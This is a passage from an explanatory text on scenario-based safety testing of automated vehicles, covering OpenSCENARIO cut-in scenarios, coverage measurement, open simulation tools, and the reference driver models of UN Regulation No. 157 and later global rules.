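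The researchers tested a real car that ran the open-source driving software Autoware on a highway track and an urban track, with virtual cars added to its surroundings. They report that their method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speedup applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough.

A speed-up of this size depends on how well the researchers know how often real drivers make each dangerous maneuver and where the system under test is likely to fail. Any error in the maneuver frequencies carries over directly into the weights. If the researchers misjudge where the system fails, the tests can miss the fault. For example, if a car brakes suddenly for a shadow on an empty road, traffic trained to cut it off will rarely expose the problem. A crash that did result from it would get a large weight, like the single failure outside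 the speed band, and could dominate the estimate.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the technique as evidence that learned methods can expose failures. This is a weaker claim than Feng and colleagues make, because exposing a failure doesn't require knowing how often it would occur. The 2026 paper also notes that rewards in reinforcement learning for driving often come too rarely to learn from, and it proposes risk fields, which give the learner a measure of danger throughout a run.

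## A cut-in written in OpenSCENARIO

The Berkeley group's searches in CARLA started from Scenic programs. Car makers and their suppliers have a standard for writing scenarios, OpenSCENARIO, which ASAM publishes as two languages. In OpenSCENARIO XML, the tester lists what each road user does and what triggers each action. In OpenSCENARIO DSL (short for domain-specific language), the tester states conditions that a run has to meet, and a tool works out how to meet them. ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 of the XML language on 19 May and version 2.2.0 of the DSL on 19 March.

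This cut-in comes from *11.1 Cut-in*, an example in ASAM's XML documentation. The ego vehicle drives in the right lane at 100 km/h. Another car starts 100 meters behind it in the lane to the left, drives at 110 km/h, and moves into the right lane once it is 20 meters ahead. The other car gains 2.8 meters every second, so it takes about 43 seconds to reach that point. It is still faster than the ego vehicle when it changes lanes, so the gap keeps growing and the cut-in is gentle. ASAM's example also has a third car farther ahead, which both versions below leave out.

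### The XML version

An XML scenario consists of a storyboard. Its opening part puts the road users in their starting positions at their starting speeds. After that come stories, which contain acts, which in turn contain maneuvers made up of events. An event pairs an action, such as a lane change, with a trigger, the condition that starts it. This extract leaves out several wrapper elements that the format requires:

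```
<ParameterDeclaration name="gap" parameterType="double" value="20"/>
...
<Act name="CutIn">
  <Event name="ChangeLane" priority="override">
    <Action name="MoveRight">
      <LaneChangeAction> ... </LaneChangeAction>
    </Action>
    <StartTrigger>
      <Condition name="PulledAhead" delay="0" conditionEdge="rising">
        <RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="Ego" value="$gap"
            relativeDistanceType="longitudinal" freespace="true"
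            rule="greaterThan"/>
      </Condition>
    </StartTrigger>
  </Event>
</Act>
```

*Scenario construction tips*, from the open-source scenario player esmini, points out that distances in OpenSCENARIO XML have no sign. The trigger's condition, a distance of more than 20 meters, is therefore already true at the start, when the other car is still behind the ego vehicle. With `conditionEdge="rising"`, the event begins when the condition changes from false to true, which first happens when the car has passed the ego vehicle and pulled 20 meters ahead. One of esmini's examples solves the same problem by adding a second condition on the time gap.

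If the ego vehicle speeds up to 115 km/h, the other car never gets ahead, so the event never starts. The run ends without a cut-in but still passes a rule about distance, and nothing in the extract would alert the tester.

To vary the gap, the tester writes a separate file that names the scenario file and gives each parameter its values:

```
<ParameterValueDistribution>
  <ScenarioFile filepath="cut_in.xosc"/>
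  <Deterministic>
    <DeterministicSingleParameterDistribution parameterName="gap">
      <DistributionRange stepWidth="5">
        <Range lowerLimit="5" upperLimit="60"/>
      </DistributionRange>
    </DeterministicSingleParameterDistribution>
  </Deterministic>
</ParameterValueDistribution>
```

This gives 12 gaps, from 5 to 60 meters. If the tester also varies the ego vehicle's speed from 80 to 130 km/h in steps of 10, a tool runs all 72 combinations. The file can also specify random draws, for example from a normal distribution, with a fixed number of runs and a seed. Together, the two files form a logical scenario. But the order of events stays the same in every run, and a cut-in from the other side needs its own scenario or further parameters.

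ASAM says the XML language is mainly used for precise, predictable scenarios, but warns that the same file may give different results in different simulators.

### The DSL version

Here is the cut-in in OpenSCENARIO DSL, after a line that imports ASAM's library of vehicles and actions:

```
scenario cut_in:
    ego: vehicle
    other: vehicle
    gap: length
    keep(gap in [5m..60m])

    do parallel:
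        ego.drive() with:
            speed([10kph..130kph], at: start)
        serial:
            get_ahead: other.drive() with:
                lane(left_of: ego)
                position(100m, behind: ego, at: start)
                position(gap, ahead_of: ego, at: end)
            change_lane: other.drive() with:
                lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
```

The first lines declare the two cars as actors and the gap as a parameter. The `keep` statement is a constraint that limits the gap to between 5 and 60 meters. Phases under `parallel` happen at the same time, and those under `serial` happen one after another. So the ego vehicle drives throughout, while the other car first gets ahead and then changes lanes.

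`get_ahead` and `change_lane` are labels. ASAM's *9.1 Writing reusable scenarios* recommends labels because they let another tester add a constraint to one phase, such as a top speed during the lane change, without editing the original program.

The program does not specify the other car's speed, so a tool may choose any value that satisfies the constraints. If the ego vehicle drives at 100 km/h and the gap is 20 meters, the other car could drive at 110 km/h for 43 seconds or at 136 km/h for 12 seconds. The tool may also choose the road, the car's color and the length of each phase. In ASAM's terms, an abstract scenario like this one represents an unlimited number of concrete scenarios.

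### A scenario as a set of runs

A trace is a record of a run, with the position, speed and lane of every car at each moment. The meaning of a DSL program is the set of traces it accepts. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues wrote out the rules for a part of the language in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (2026). For a trace that runs from time t to time t′:

- two phases under `serial` hold if there is a moment t″ in between such that the first phase holds from t to t″ and the second from t″ to t′
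- two phases under `parallel` hold if both hold from t to t′
- two phases under `one_of` hold if at least one of them does
- `drive` holds if the car keeps moving forward along the road and meets the conditions attached to the start and end of the phase

The program accepts a run in which the other car is 20 meters ahead after 43 seconds and in the right lane three seconds later. In that run, t″ is 43 seconds.

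Now suppose that the car stays in the left lane until it is 200 meters ahead and only then moves over. No one would call that a cut-in, but the program accepts this run as well. At 43 seconds, the car was in the left lane and 20 meters ahead, so `get_ahead` can end there. `change_lane` only requires the car to be in the ego vehicle's lane at the end, however long that takes. To exclude such runs, the tester has to add a line to the second phase:

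```
                position([5m..60m], ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

Bartocci and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in a program for overtaking. The program required car A to start behind car B in the same lane, later be to B's left, and end up ahead of B in B's lane. Their tool produced a run in which A moved left and B then followed it into the left lane, behind A. This run met every condition, though A never returned to its original lane. The researchers then constrained B's lane at the start and end of the run, but B could still change lanes and come back in between.

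A tester who reads only the program can easily miss such gaps, because the intended run satisfies the program. Generating runs and watching a few of them is a better check.

The rules determine which finished runs count, but ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* leaves the choice of each next step to the tool. Any method is valid if the program accepts the resulting traces, so two tools can follow the standard and never generate the same run. ASAM acknowledges that the more abstract a scenario is, the less likely another user is to reproduce the same tests.

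A tester can also check a recording against the same definition. ASAM says the DSL also suits test tracks and the analysis of real driving data. At GoMentum, where people started the pedestrian platform by hand, such a check could have shown which runs were staged as planned.

### From chip testing to road testing

The DSL grew out of M-SDL, the Measurable Scenario Description Language, which the Israeli company Foretellix published in 2019. ASAM lists Foretellix among the standard's authors. Yoav Hollander, one of Foretellix's founders, had earlier created *e*, a language for testing chip designs. The words `keep`, `extend`, `emit` and `cover` in OpenSCENARIO DSL all appear in *e*.

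Chip designers can't test every input to a processor, just as carmakers can't test every road. In the 1990s, they began writing constraints that describe legal inputs and having a program generate random inputs that satisfy them. Random tests don't guarantee that anything interesting happens, so engineers also listed in advance the situations the tests had to reach. For example, the processor might have to write to a memory address and immediately read it back while a buffer is full. The tool counted how often each situation occurred, and the engineers changed the constraints when one never did.

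In an early concept paper, ASAM planned OpenSCENARIO 2.0 as a full superset of the XML language. The two have since become parallel standards, and ASAM encourages but does not require their alignment. The 2.0 release is dated 20 July 2022 (ASAM, 2022), but *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) dates it to July 2020.

### Buckets, crosses and the moment of sampling

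The DSL has two statements for collecting data, which ASAM's *7.5 Coverage* explains. With `cover`, the tester declares values that the tests ought to reach. With `record`, the tester stores a result, such as a safety measure or the version number of the driving software. For the cut-in, the tester could add these lines to the scenario:

```
    var merge_speed: speed = sample(ego.speed, @change_lane.start)
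    cover(merge_speed, unit: kph, range: [10..130], every: 10)
    cover(gap, unit: m, buckets: [5, 10, 15, 25, 40, 60])
    cover(speed_by_gap, items: [merge_speed, gap])
```

A speed can take any value, so the tool sorts speeds into ranges called buckets. Steps of 10 km/h from 10 to 130 km/h give 12 buckets. The tester can also set the boundaries by hand. Here, six boundaries sort the gaps into five buckets, with narrower buckets for short gaps.

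By default, the tool reads each value when the scenario ends. This works for the gap parameter, which is constant throughout a run, but not for the ego vehicle's speed, which changes. Suppose the other car moves over when the ego vehicle is driving at 125 km/h, and the ego vehicle brakes to 75 km/h by the end. The default would then fill the bucket for 70 to 80 km/h, and the tester would believe that nobody had tested a cut-in at high speed. The first line avoids this by storing the speed at the start of the lane change.

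The last line crosses the two items, so the tool counts every combination of a speed bucket and a gap bucket, which makes 12 × 5 = 60 cells. The tester can also set a target for how many times each bucket has to occur. ASAM gives 50 as an example, and 50 runs in each of 60 cells would take at least 3,000 runs. Crossing the cells with ten buckets for the other car's relative speed would make 600 cells.

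Some cells may be impossible to fill. If the other vehicle is a truck with a speed limiter set at 90 km/h, it cannot get ahead of an ego vehicle that holds a higher speed. The four speed buckets above 90 km/h then stay empty for all five gaps. The tests can fill at most 40 of the 60 cells, so a coverage score over all 60 could not exceed 67%.

The tester can lower the top of the range to 90 km/h or use an `ignore` condition to drop unwanted values. But an item's condition may refer only to that item and to constants, so in a campaign with both cars and trucks, a condition on the speed item can't exclude high speeds only for trucks.

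A cell may also be empty by chance. If each run were equally likely to land in any of the 40 possible cells, it would take about 170 runs on average to hit every cell at least once. After 100 runs, about three would be empty. The count doesn't show which empty cells are impossible, so someone has to work out whether each one can be reached or search for a run that fills it.

ASAM describes coverage as the share of buckets reached. If an item has five buckets and the runs have reached three, the score is 60%. But version 2.1 of the standard doesn't specify how to calculate the score, so two tools may give different scores for the same runs. A high score also doesn't mean the car passed, because a collision fills a bucket just as a safe run does.

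The tester uses `record` to judge the car. ASAM's example stores the time to collision (how long the cars would take to touch if both kept their speed) at the end of the lane change. A threshold on a recorded value can give a pass or fail. ASAM also suggests grades from 0 to 1 that depend on the situation, since braking very hard is a fault on an empty road but may be the right response in an emergency.

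A value sampled at one moment misses what happens later. The time to collision at the end of the lane change may look comfortable even if the other car brakes sharply three seconds afterward. A tester who wants the smallest distance during the whole run, as in the Berkeley experiments, has to compute and record it.

### What a cross can reveal about a shortcut

Crosses also help with confounded features, such as the indicator and the lane change in the earlier example of a learned driver. A tester can declare a true-or-false item for each feature and cross the two items, which gives four cells.

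If the two cells where only one feature occurs stay empty, the tester can see that the tests haven't separated the two features. To fill those cells, the scenario has to allow a car that signals but stays in its lane. The cut-in program above excludes this because its last phase requires a lane change.

As with hand-picked variants, this works only for features that somebody thought to declare.

### Distributions in one language, coverage in the other

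If a tester writes `Range(5, 60)` for the gap in Scenic, a tenth of the draws will fall between 5 and 10.5 meters. The DSL constraint `keep(gap in [5m..60m])` only determines which gaps are allowed, so a tool that chose 5 meters every time would still conform to the standard.

ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) states that version 2.2.0 has no built-in distribution function, but that testers can call outside code to supply one. Oddly, the variation file for the other OpenSCENARIO language, the XML version, does include distributions.

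A failure rate therefore means different things in the two languages. The 21% violation rate in the red-light experiment was measured over a known distribution. A 21% rate from a DSL tool would depend on how the tool picks values, and a different tool could produce 5% or 50% from the same program.

Scenic has no statement like `cover`, so a tester who wants to know which combinations have occurred has to record the values and count them, or use a toolkit such as VerifAI. Paracosm's built-in coverage measure applies the same formula to every test, whereas in the DSL the tester declares which combinations matter.

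A tester could use both approaches, with distributions to estimate how often something goes wrong and declared cells to find cases that were never tested.

### What runs in open tools in 2026

Support for the XML language is fairly common, though often for older versions. ScenarioRunner, the tool that runs scenarios in CARLA, supports version 1.0 with some features missing, according to its documentation, *OpenSCENARIO Support*. The engine in openPASS, an open-source traffic simulation, reads version 1.1.1.

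Foretellix sells a complete toolchain for the DSL, but open tools are new. Even the examples in ASAM's *Annex A* are not ready to run in a simulator. Three papers from 2026 describe open research tools that run programs written in parts of the language.

RoadLogic, the tool by Bartocci and colleagues, appeared in March. It works in several steps:

1. It translates the program into a graph in which each phase is a point and each condition is an arrow between points.
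2. A logic solver looks for a plan on a grid, with cells one lane wide and one meter long.
3. A motion planner turns the plan into smooth driving in the CommonRoad simulator.
4. A monitor compares the finished run with the graph from the first step and rejects the run if it doesn't match.

The researchers tried seven programs, mostly for following, overtaking and changing lanes. They generated ten runs of each, most within minutes, and all 70 satisfied their programs. But runs of the same program were very similar, because the solver usually makes a new plan by changing the last step of the old one. When the researchers drew parameters such as the starting distance at random, 50 times per program, the runs varied much more, but some broke their specification or took too long. The hardest program was the overtaking scenario in which the slower car has to keep its lane. That constraint prevents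 the false overtake, but it made runs much harder to find.

The monitor catches errors by the solver and the motion planner, but not errors in the translation, because the monitor and the solver's goals come from the same graph. It also can't catch a program that fails to express what the tester meant. RoadLogic handles only part of the language. Its motion planner drives every car, so the study generated test situations but didn't test a separate driving system.

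Gamage and Gamage's CARLA compiler followed in April. It turns DSL programs into behavior trees, which determine the action each actor performs at every step, and it needs no solver. In the demonstration, a truck overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in and brakes. The ego vehicle changes lane and flashes its headlights, and both vehicles stop before an obstacle.

The program scripts both the truck's maneuver and the ego vehicle's evasive maneuver, and fixes the cruising speed at 35 km/h, so it shows that the compiler can run one concrete scenario but not that it can generate variants of an abstract one. The paper's list of supported features includes neither `cover` nor `record`, and without them a tester can't measure which situations the runs have covered.

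The demonstration also puts "drive at this speed" and "wait until the truck is close" under `one_of`, and the compiler runs both until one finishes. But under the rules Bartocci and colleagues wrote out, `one_of` accepts a run that satisfies either alternative, so the ego vehicle could drive on without ever waiting for the truck. The DSL has `until` for ending an action on a condition. Because of this difference in `one_of`, a program written for this compiler might mean something else in another tool, which a standard is supposed to prevent.

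In June, the same researchers presented a follow-up with measurements, *OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026). When the truck stopped and signaled the ego vehicle's script, the ego vehicle reacted 100 milliseconds (two simulation steps) later. The researchers also had a car brake from 80 km/h under three conditions.

| Road and braking command | Highest deceleration | Distance by formula | Distance in CARLA |
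|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, as hard as possible | 12.0 m/s² | 20.6 m | 28.3 m |
| Dry, smooth | 2.5 m/s² | 98.7 m | 95.2 m |
| Wet, as hard as possible | 3.5 m/s² | 70.5 m | 125.4 m |

The formula assumes that the car brakes at its maximum deceleration throughout. Gamage and Gamage attribute the extra 55 meters on the wet road to tire slip and hydroplaning, and treat the differences as evidence of realistic physics. But they didn't compare the simulated car with a real one or isolate the cause. The average deceleration on the wet road was only about 2 m/s², half of what a friction coefficient of 0.4 allows. The same braking command did give a much longer stop on the wet road, which shows that the DSL commands reach CARLA's physics.

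The researchers describe OSC2Runner as compliant with version 2.2, but they leave full compliance with 2.2.0 to future work. They claim that older tools react late to events, but they did not run the same scenario in an older tool for comparison. They expect OSC2Runner to slow down with dozens of cars because it evaluates conditions in Python.

Autoware, the open-source driving software that Feng and colleagues tested, has a scenario runner that reads only OpenSCENARIO XML 1.2, so it could not run Scenic scenarios. Ito and Azumi (2026) added Scenic to it in *VAST*, published in September. They chose Scenic over the DSL because distributions are part of its core and because they consider the DSL harder to learn. Their tool translates Autoware's maps into regions that Scenic can use, and it advances the simulation only when Scenic requests the next step.

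They tested it at an intersection with blind corners, where another vehicle approaches from the side. With vehicles placed anywhere on the approach road and released after a random delay, 10 of 25 runs were close calls by the researchers' definition. When the program placed them near the intersection and released them as the ego vehicle approached, 20 of 25 were. The average time to find a close call fell from 260 seconds to 110. The vehicles in the second group also drove faster, averaging 11.5 m/s instead of 7.5, so the improvement can't be attributed to placement alone.

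In a second experiment, a vehicle ran a red light at an intersection with poor visibility. Autoware crashed in 39 of 50 runs when it relied only on its own sensors, and in 20 of 50 when it also received the positions of hidden road users from a simulated roadside system. That system reported exact positions from the simulator without delay or loss, so a real one would probably help less.

Ito and Azumi also timed scene generation and simulation. Scenic generated a scene in less than 0.1 seconds, even with 16 other vehicles, while the simulation took 155 seconds and ran at a fifth of real time. The tool also restarts the simulator and Autoware between scenarios. At 155 seconds per run, filling 60 cells with 50 runs each would take more than five days on one machine, even if every run landed in a cell that still needed runs.

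## The cut-in test in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping

A scenario program can produce cut-ins so abrupt that no driver could avoid a crash, and a regulator cannot reasonably reject a car for crashing in those. UN Regulation No. 157 distinguishes these from avoidable cut-ins by comparing the car with a simulated human driver. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and ask the driver to take over when the systems reach their limits. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which is dated 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021.

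The first version of the regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended text from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, took effect in January 2023 and allows up to 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to bring the car to a safe stop. The central requirement is that the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable."

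An annex describes three situations in which a crash may be hard to avoid. They are the cut-in, the cut-out, and sudden braking by the car ahead. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals, for example, a stopped vehicle. The annex describes each situation by parameters, which for a cut-in are mainly the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, and the other car's sideways speed. Each description amounts to a logical scenario, and the simulated driver's performance determines which parts of its parameter space are preventable and which are unpreventable.

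### How the simulated driver brakes

The annex offers two driver models. The simpler one, which we can call the braking model, works like this in a cut-in:

1. The driver ignores the other car until its center is more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, because cars normally wander by about that much.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. The driver sees a danger only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds.
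4. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
5. The deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.59 m/s².

The driver never steers around the other car. The braking figures assume a friction coefficient of 1.0, which means good tires on dry asphalt. The calculations below leave out the annex's higher braking value of 0.85 g, which applies when the other car is fully in front.

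Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h moves in front of it. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. If full braking began at once after the 0.75-second delay, the driver would need a gap of

5.56 × 0.75 + 5.56² / (2 × 7.59) = 4.2 + 2.0 = 6.2 meters

Because the brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, the car closes in by another 1.6 meters, which raises the required gap to 7.8 meters. A crash at a gap of 7 meters is therefore unpreventable, and the system doesn't have to avoid it. If the brakes reached full force instantly, the driver would avoid the crash, so the system would have to avoid it too.

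Repeating this calculation for other closing speeds gives the boundary. The last column shows the results of a separate formula in the main text of the regulation, explained below.

| Closing speed | Gap needed, full braking at once | Gap needed, with build-up | Gap in the binding formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.6 m | 3.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 6.2 m | 7.8 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 10.8 m | 13.2 m | 8.7 m |
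| 40 km/h | 16.5 m | 19.7 m | 14.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 23.1 m | 27.2 m | 20.9 m |

On a grid with gaps in steps of 5 meters, and with the build-up included, the shortest preventable gap is 5 meters at a closing speed of 10 km/h, 10 meters at 20 km/h, 15 meters at 30 km/h, 20 meters at 40 km/h and 30 meters at 50 km/h. Leaving out the build-up would change only one cell, the 25-meter gap at 50 km/h. The annex includes grids of this kind, made by simulation, for ego speeds from 20 to 60 km/h.

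The gaps in the two middle columns apply from the moment the driver has finished evaluating the risk, which depends on the other car's sideways speed. At 1 m/s, the car takes 0.375 seconds to drift out of its normal range, and the evaluation takes another 0.4 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the gap shrinks by 4.3 meters in that time, so it has to be about 12.1 meters when the sideways movement starts.

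### Where the braking model gives out

The annex has no grids above 60 km/h, where the 2-second threshold can come too late for the driver to avoid a crash. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the driver needs a gap of 35.7 meters, but a time to collision of 2 seconds corresponds to only 33.3 meters. A driver who starts to react only at the threshold will therefore crash, even if the other car merged 200 meters ahead. This happens at any closing speed above about 52 km/h. An ego vehicle limited to 60 km/h reaches such closing speeds only behind a car that has nearly stopped, but one driving at 130 km/h reaches them behind a truck driving at 70 km/h.

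The modeled driver does better when the car ahead brakes suddenly. According to the annex, a driver following 2 seconds behind can avoid a crash even if the car ahead brakes at 1 g. With the constants above, the driver stops with about 5 meters to spare at 60 km/h and half a meter at 130 km/h.

### The formula in the main text

The annex calls its driver models guidance. The main text contains a binding rule for cut-ins, which uses no model of perception. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision is greater than

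v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in m/s. This is the time needed by a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. The rule measures it when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 meters over the lane marking, and applies only if the other car is slower, keeps its speed, and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

The formula's gaps apply at a later moment than the braking model's, which is partly why they look much shorter. Assume lanes 3.5 meters wide, a car 1.8 meters wide that starts in the middle of its lane, and a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The simulated driver then has a head start of almost 0.4 seconds, and at a closing speed of 20 km/h can still avoid the crash if the gap is 5.7 meters when the wheel crosses the line. The formula requires the system to avoid a crash at 4.5 meters, so a system that only matched the simulated driver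 would break the binding rule in some of these cut-ins. If the car drifts over at 0.5 m/s, the simulated driver has much more warning and does better than the formula requires. Above about 1.6 m/s, the sideways movement is too brief for the rule to apply.

In situations outside its specific rules, the original regulation required the system to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to a copy on the legal database Lexploria. The amended text accepts that a system may not avoid every crash in such situations, but forbids it to switch itself off in them.

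### Drivers who anticipate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) objected that the reference drivers either do nothing or brake as hard as they can. Its study *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared the regulation's formula and braking model with two alternatives. Real drivers often slow down early, which prevents an emergency, and a driver model that omits this will classify some avoidable crashes as unpreventable.

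One alternative, from industry, was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced it as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. A driver who prepared for anything others might do could not drive at all, so RSS has the car prepare for a reasonable worst case. It also sets rules for other drivers, such as not cutting in recklessly. In the JRC's comparison, RSS still reacted in an all-or-nothing way.

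The other alternative was the JRC's own fuzzy safety model, which the amended regulation includes as the second driver model in its annex. It uses two measures of danger, each between 0 and 1:

- The proactive measure assumes that the other car might brake at 7 m/s². It is 0 if the ego vehicle could still stop behind it by braking comfortably at 4 m/s² after 0.75 seconds, with some distance to spare. It rises to 1 as the gap shrinks to what the ego vehicle would need at its maximum of 6 m/s².
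- The critical measure assumes that the other car keeps its speed. It rises from 0 to 1 between the gaps at which comfortable and maximum braking would just avoid a crash.

If only the proactive measure is above zero, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² times that measure. If the critical measure is above zero too, the deceleration lies between 4 and 6 m/s². For example, if the ego vehicle drives at 110 km/h and a car at 90 km/h cuts in, the regulation's constants give a proactive measure of 0 beyond 99 meters and 1 below 58 meters. At 80 meters, it is 0.46, so the driver slows gently, at 1.9 m/s², while the braking model would not brake yet.

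With the same two cars and a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the braking model needs a gap of about 12.1 meters at the start of the sideways movement to avoid a collision. The fuzzy model needs between 8.0 and 8.9 meters, calculated for constant braking at 6 and 4 m/s² respectively after the delay and build-up. It brakes less hard but reacts about 0.8 seconds earlier, as soon as the other car starts to move toward it. A cut-in at 10 meters is therefore preventable under the fuzzy model but not under the braking model.

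The JRC reports that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cases, and that its model classified real traffic situations better than the other three. The JRC was evaluating its own model, though it used real traffic data. A driver who slows for every car merging 80 meters ahead would annoy other drivers on a busy motorway, and the 2017 paper on RSS warned against overly defensive driving for this reason. That objection is weaker against a reference driver, because the system under test only has to avoid the same crashes and may drive differently.

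A more serious problem is that the annex allows guidance from either model without specifying which one applies when their results differ. A manufacturer whose car crashes at 10 meters could cite the braking model in its defense.

Researchers also use these models outside the approval process. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses four reference drivers as the systems under test to show that the effect of the scenario parameters depends on which system is driving. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds the fuzzy model, with the regulation's constants, into a method for generating hostile traffic. Koren and colleagues wanted to count only collisions that were the car's fault, and a reference driver provides one way to define fault.

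### ISO 34502 and the global regulation

ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, sets out a scenario-based safety evaluation for automated driving on motorways and similar roads. Evaluators also judge whether a crash was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The standard covers disturbances from traffic, disturbances to perception, such as glare, and disturbances to vehicle control, such as a gust of wind. A model based only on distances and speeds cannot represent a driver blinded by the sun, so perception and control disturbances need different reference drivers.

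On 24 June 2026, the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which are not limited to motorways. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical rules, one for each of two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. The United States, China and Canada belong instead to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this recognition.

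The version for the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that under the 1998 agreement, each country decides through its own process how much to incorporate. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing more detailed mandatory standards.

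The new rules keep the competent and careful human driver as the standard, but they are not centered on a formula like the one for cut-ins. In a session report included in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests.

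The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, supported adopting the general standard but told the American regulator that it "lacks objective measurement criteria," since the draft defines neither the human baseline nor how to show that a system matches it. The group also criticized a flat ban on causing collisions, because stopping distances and reaction times make some of them unavoidable. Regulation 157 already accounts for this in cut-ins, because its driver models use those distances and times to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

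UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 under which each manufacturer explains how it applies the standard, either with a reference driver or by describing the expected behavior. This is flexible enough for city streets, where there is no agreed model of a careful driver, but two companies could judge the same crash differently, as the two models in Regulation 157 already do. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum will consider the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect.

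### Which failures count

The same principle applies to any agent. A failure counts against it only if a reference agent could have succeeded in the same situation. If a search finds 100 crashes and a reference driver avoids 15 of them in the same runs, those 15 are the ones to investigate first, because the other 85 may show only that the search can create impossible situations.

The comparison is fair only if the reference agent faces the same conditions as the system. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, no car can brake at 7.59 m/s², and the 6.2 meters in the first calculation become 8.1. A tester who kept the dry-road braking rate for the reference agent would blame the system for crashes that no car could avoid. The reference agent should also get no information that the system lacks, such as the exact position of a car hidden behind a truck.

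A reference agent that passes a scenario proves that the scenario can be passed, but a better driver might also pass scenarios that the agent fails. The annex to Regulation 157 notes that automated systems may avoid some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards. The main text requires a system to avoid any collision that it safely can.

Testers can still use unpreventable cases to tell good systems from bad ones by recording the impact speed. In a cut-in at 10 meters with a closing speed of 40 km/h, the braking model has barely begun to slow when it hits the other car at about 11 m/s. A system that braked at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds would also crash, but at about 7 m/s.

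## ScenicRules and the choice of which scenarios to run

UN Regulation No. 157 describes three hard situations on a motorway. On city streets, a few road users, each with a few possible positions and maneuvers, produce more situations than anyone can simulate, so a tester has to choose. *ScenicRules*, a benchmark that researchers at Berkeley and Iowa State University presented in February 2026, uses an algorithm for part of this choice. It contains 200 Scenic programs for ordinary traffic and 27 for near-accidents, along with 19 driving rules in order of priority.

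### Scenarios as short codes

For ordinary traffic, the tester specifies the ego vehicle's maneuver and the type, position and maneuver of every other road user, and a generator writes the Scenic program. A vehicle can go straight, turn left, turn right, change lanes or follow its lane. It can start ahead of the ego vehicle, behind it, in the faster or slower lane, in an opposing lane, or in a lane that conflicts with the ego vehicle's path. A pedestrian can cross the street or walk along the sidewalk. With up to three other road users, the researchers count more than a million combinations.

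ScenicRules writes each scenario as a code so that scenarios can be compared. The first element is the ego vehicle's maneuver, and each pair after it gives another road user's position and maneuver. Suppose 1 means going straight, 2 turning left and 3 turning right, and A means ahead, B behind and C in the faster lane. The code `3 A 1 C 2` then describes an ego vehicle turning right, with one car ahead going straight and another in the faster lane turning left.

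The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of elements in which they differ. `3 A 1 C 2` and `3 C 2 B 1` differ in four places, but the second code lists the car in the faster lane first. With the cars in the other order, it becomes `3 B 1 C 2`, which differs from the first code only in whether the other car is ahead or behind. The researchers therefore try every order of the other road users and use the smallest distance.

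### Choosing 100 codes

The selection method, greedy k-center selection, comes from machine learning, where people use it to pick a small training set that represents a large one:

1. Start with one code.
2. For every code not yet chosen, find the distance to the nearest chosen code.
3. Add the code for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 100 codes.

The researchers did this for two kinds of traffic. With two other vehicles there are 1,616 feasible codes, and adding a pedestrian doubles the number to 3,232. In both cases, every code left out was within distance 2 of a chosen one. With the pedestrian, each of the 3,132 codes left out therefore shares at least five of its seven elements with one of the 100 chosen.

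Changing two elements can still make a large difference. When the ego vehicle and the car ahead of it are both going straight, the danger is that the car ahead brakes. If that car is instead in an opposing lane and turning left, it crosses the ego vehicle's path. The Hamming distance also counts every change equally, so moving a car from the faster lane to the slower lane counts as much as moving it from behind the ego vehicle into its path.

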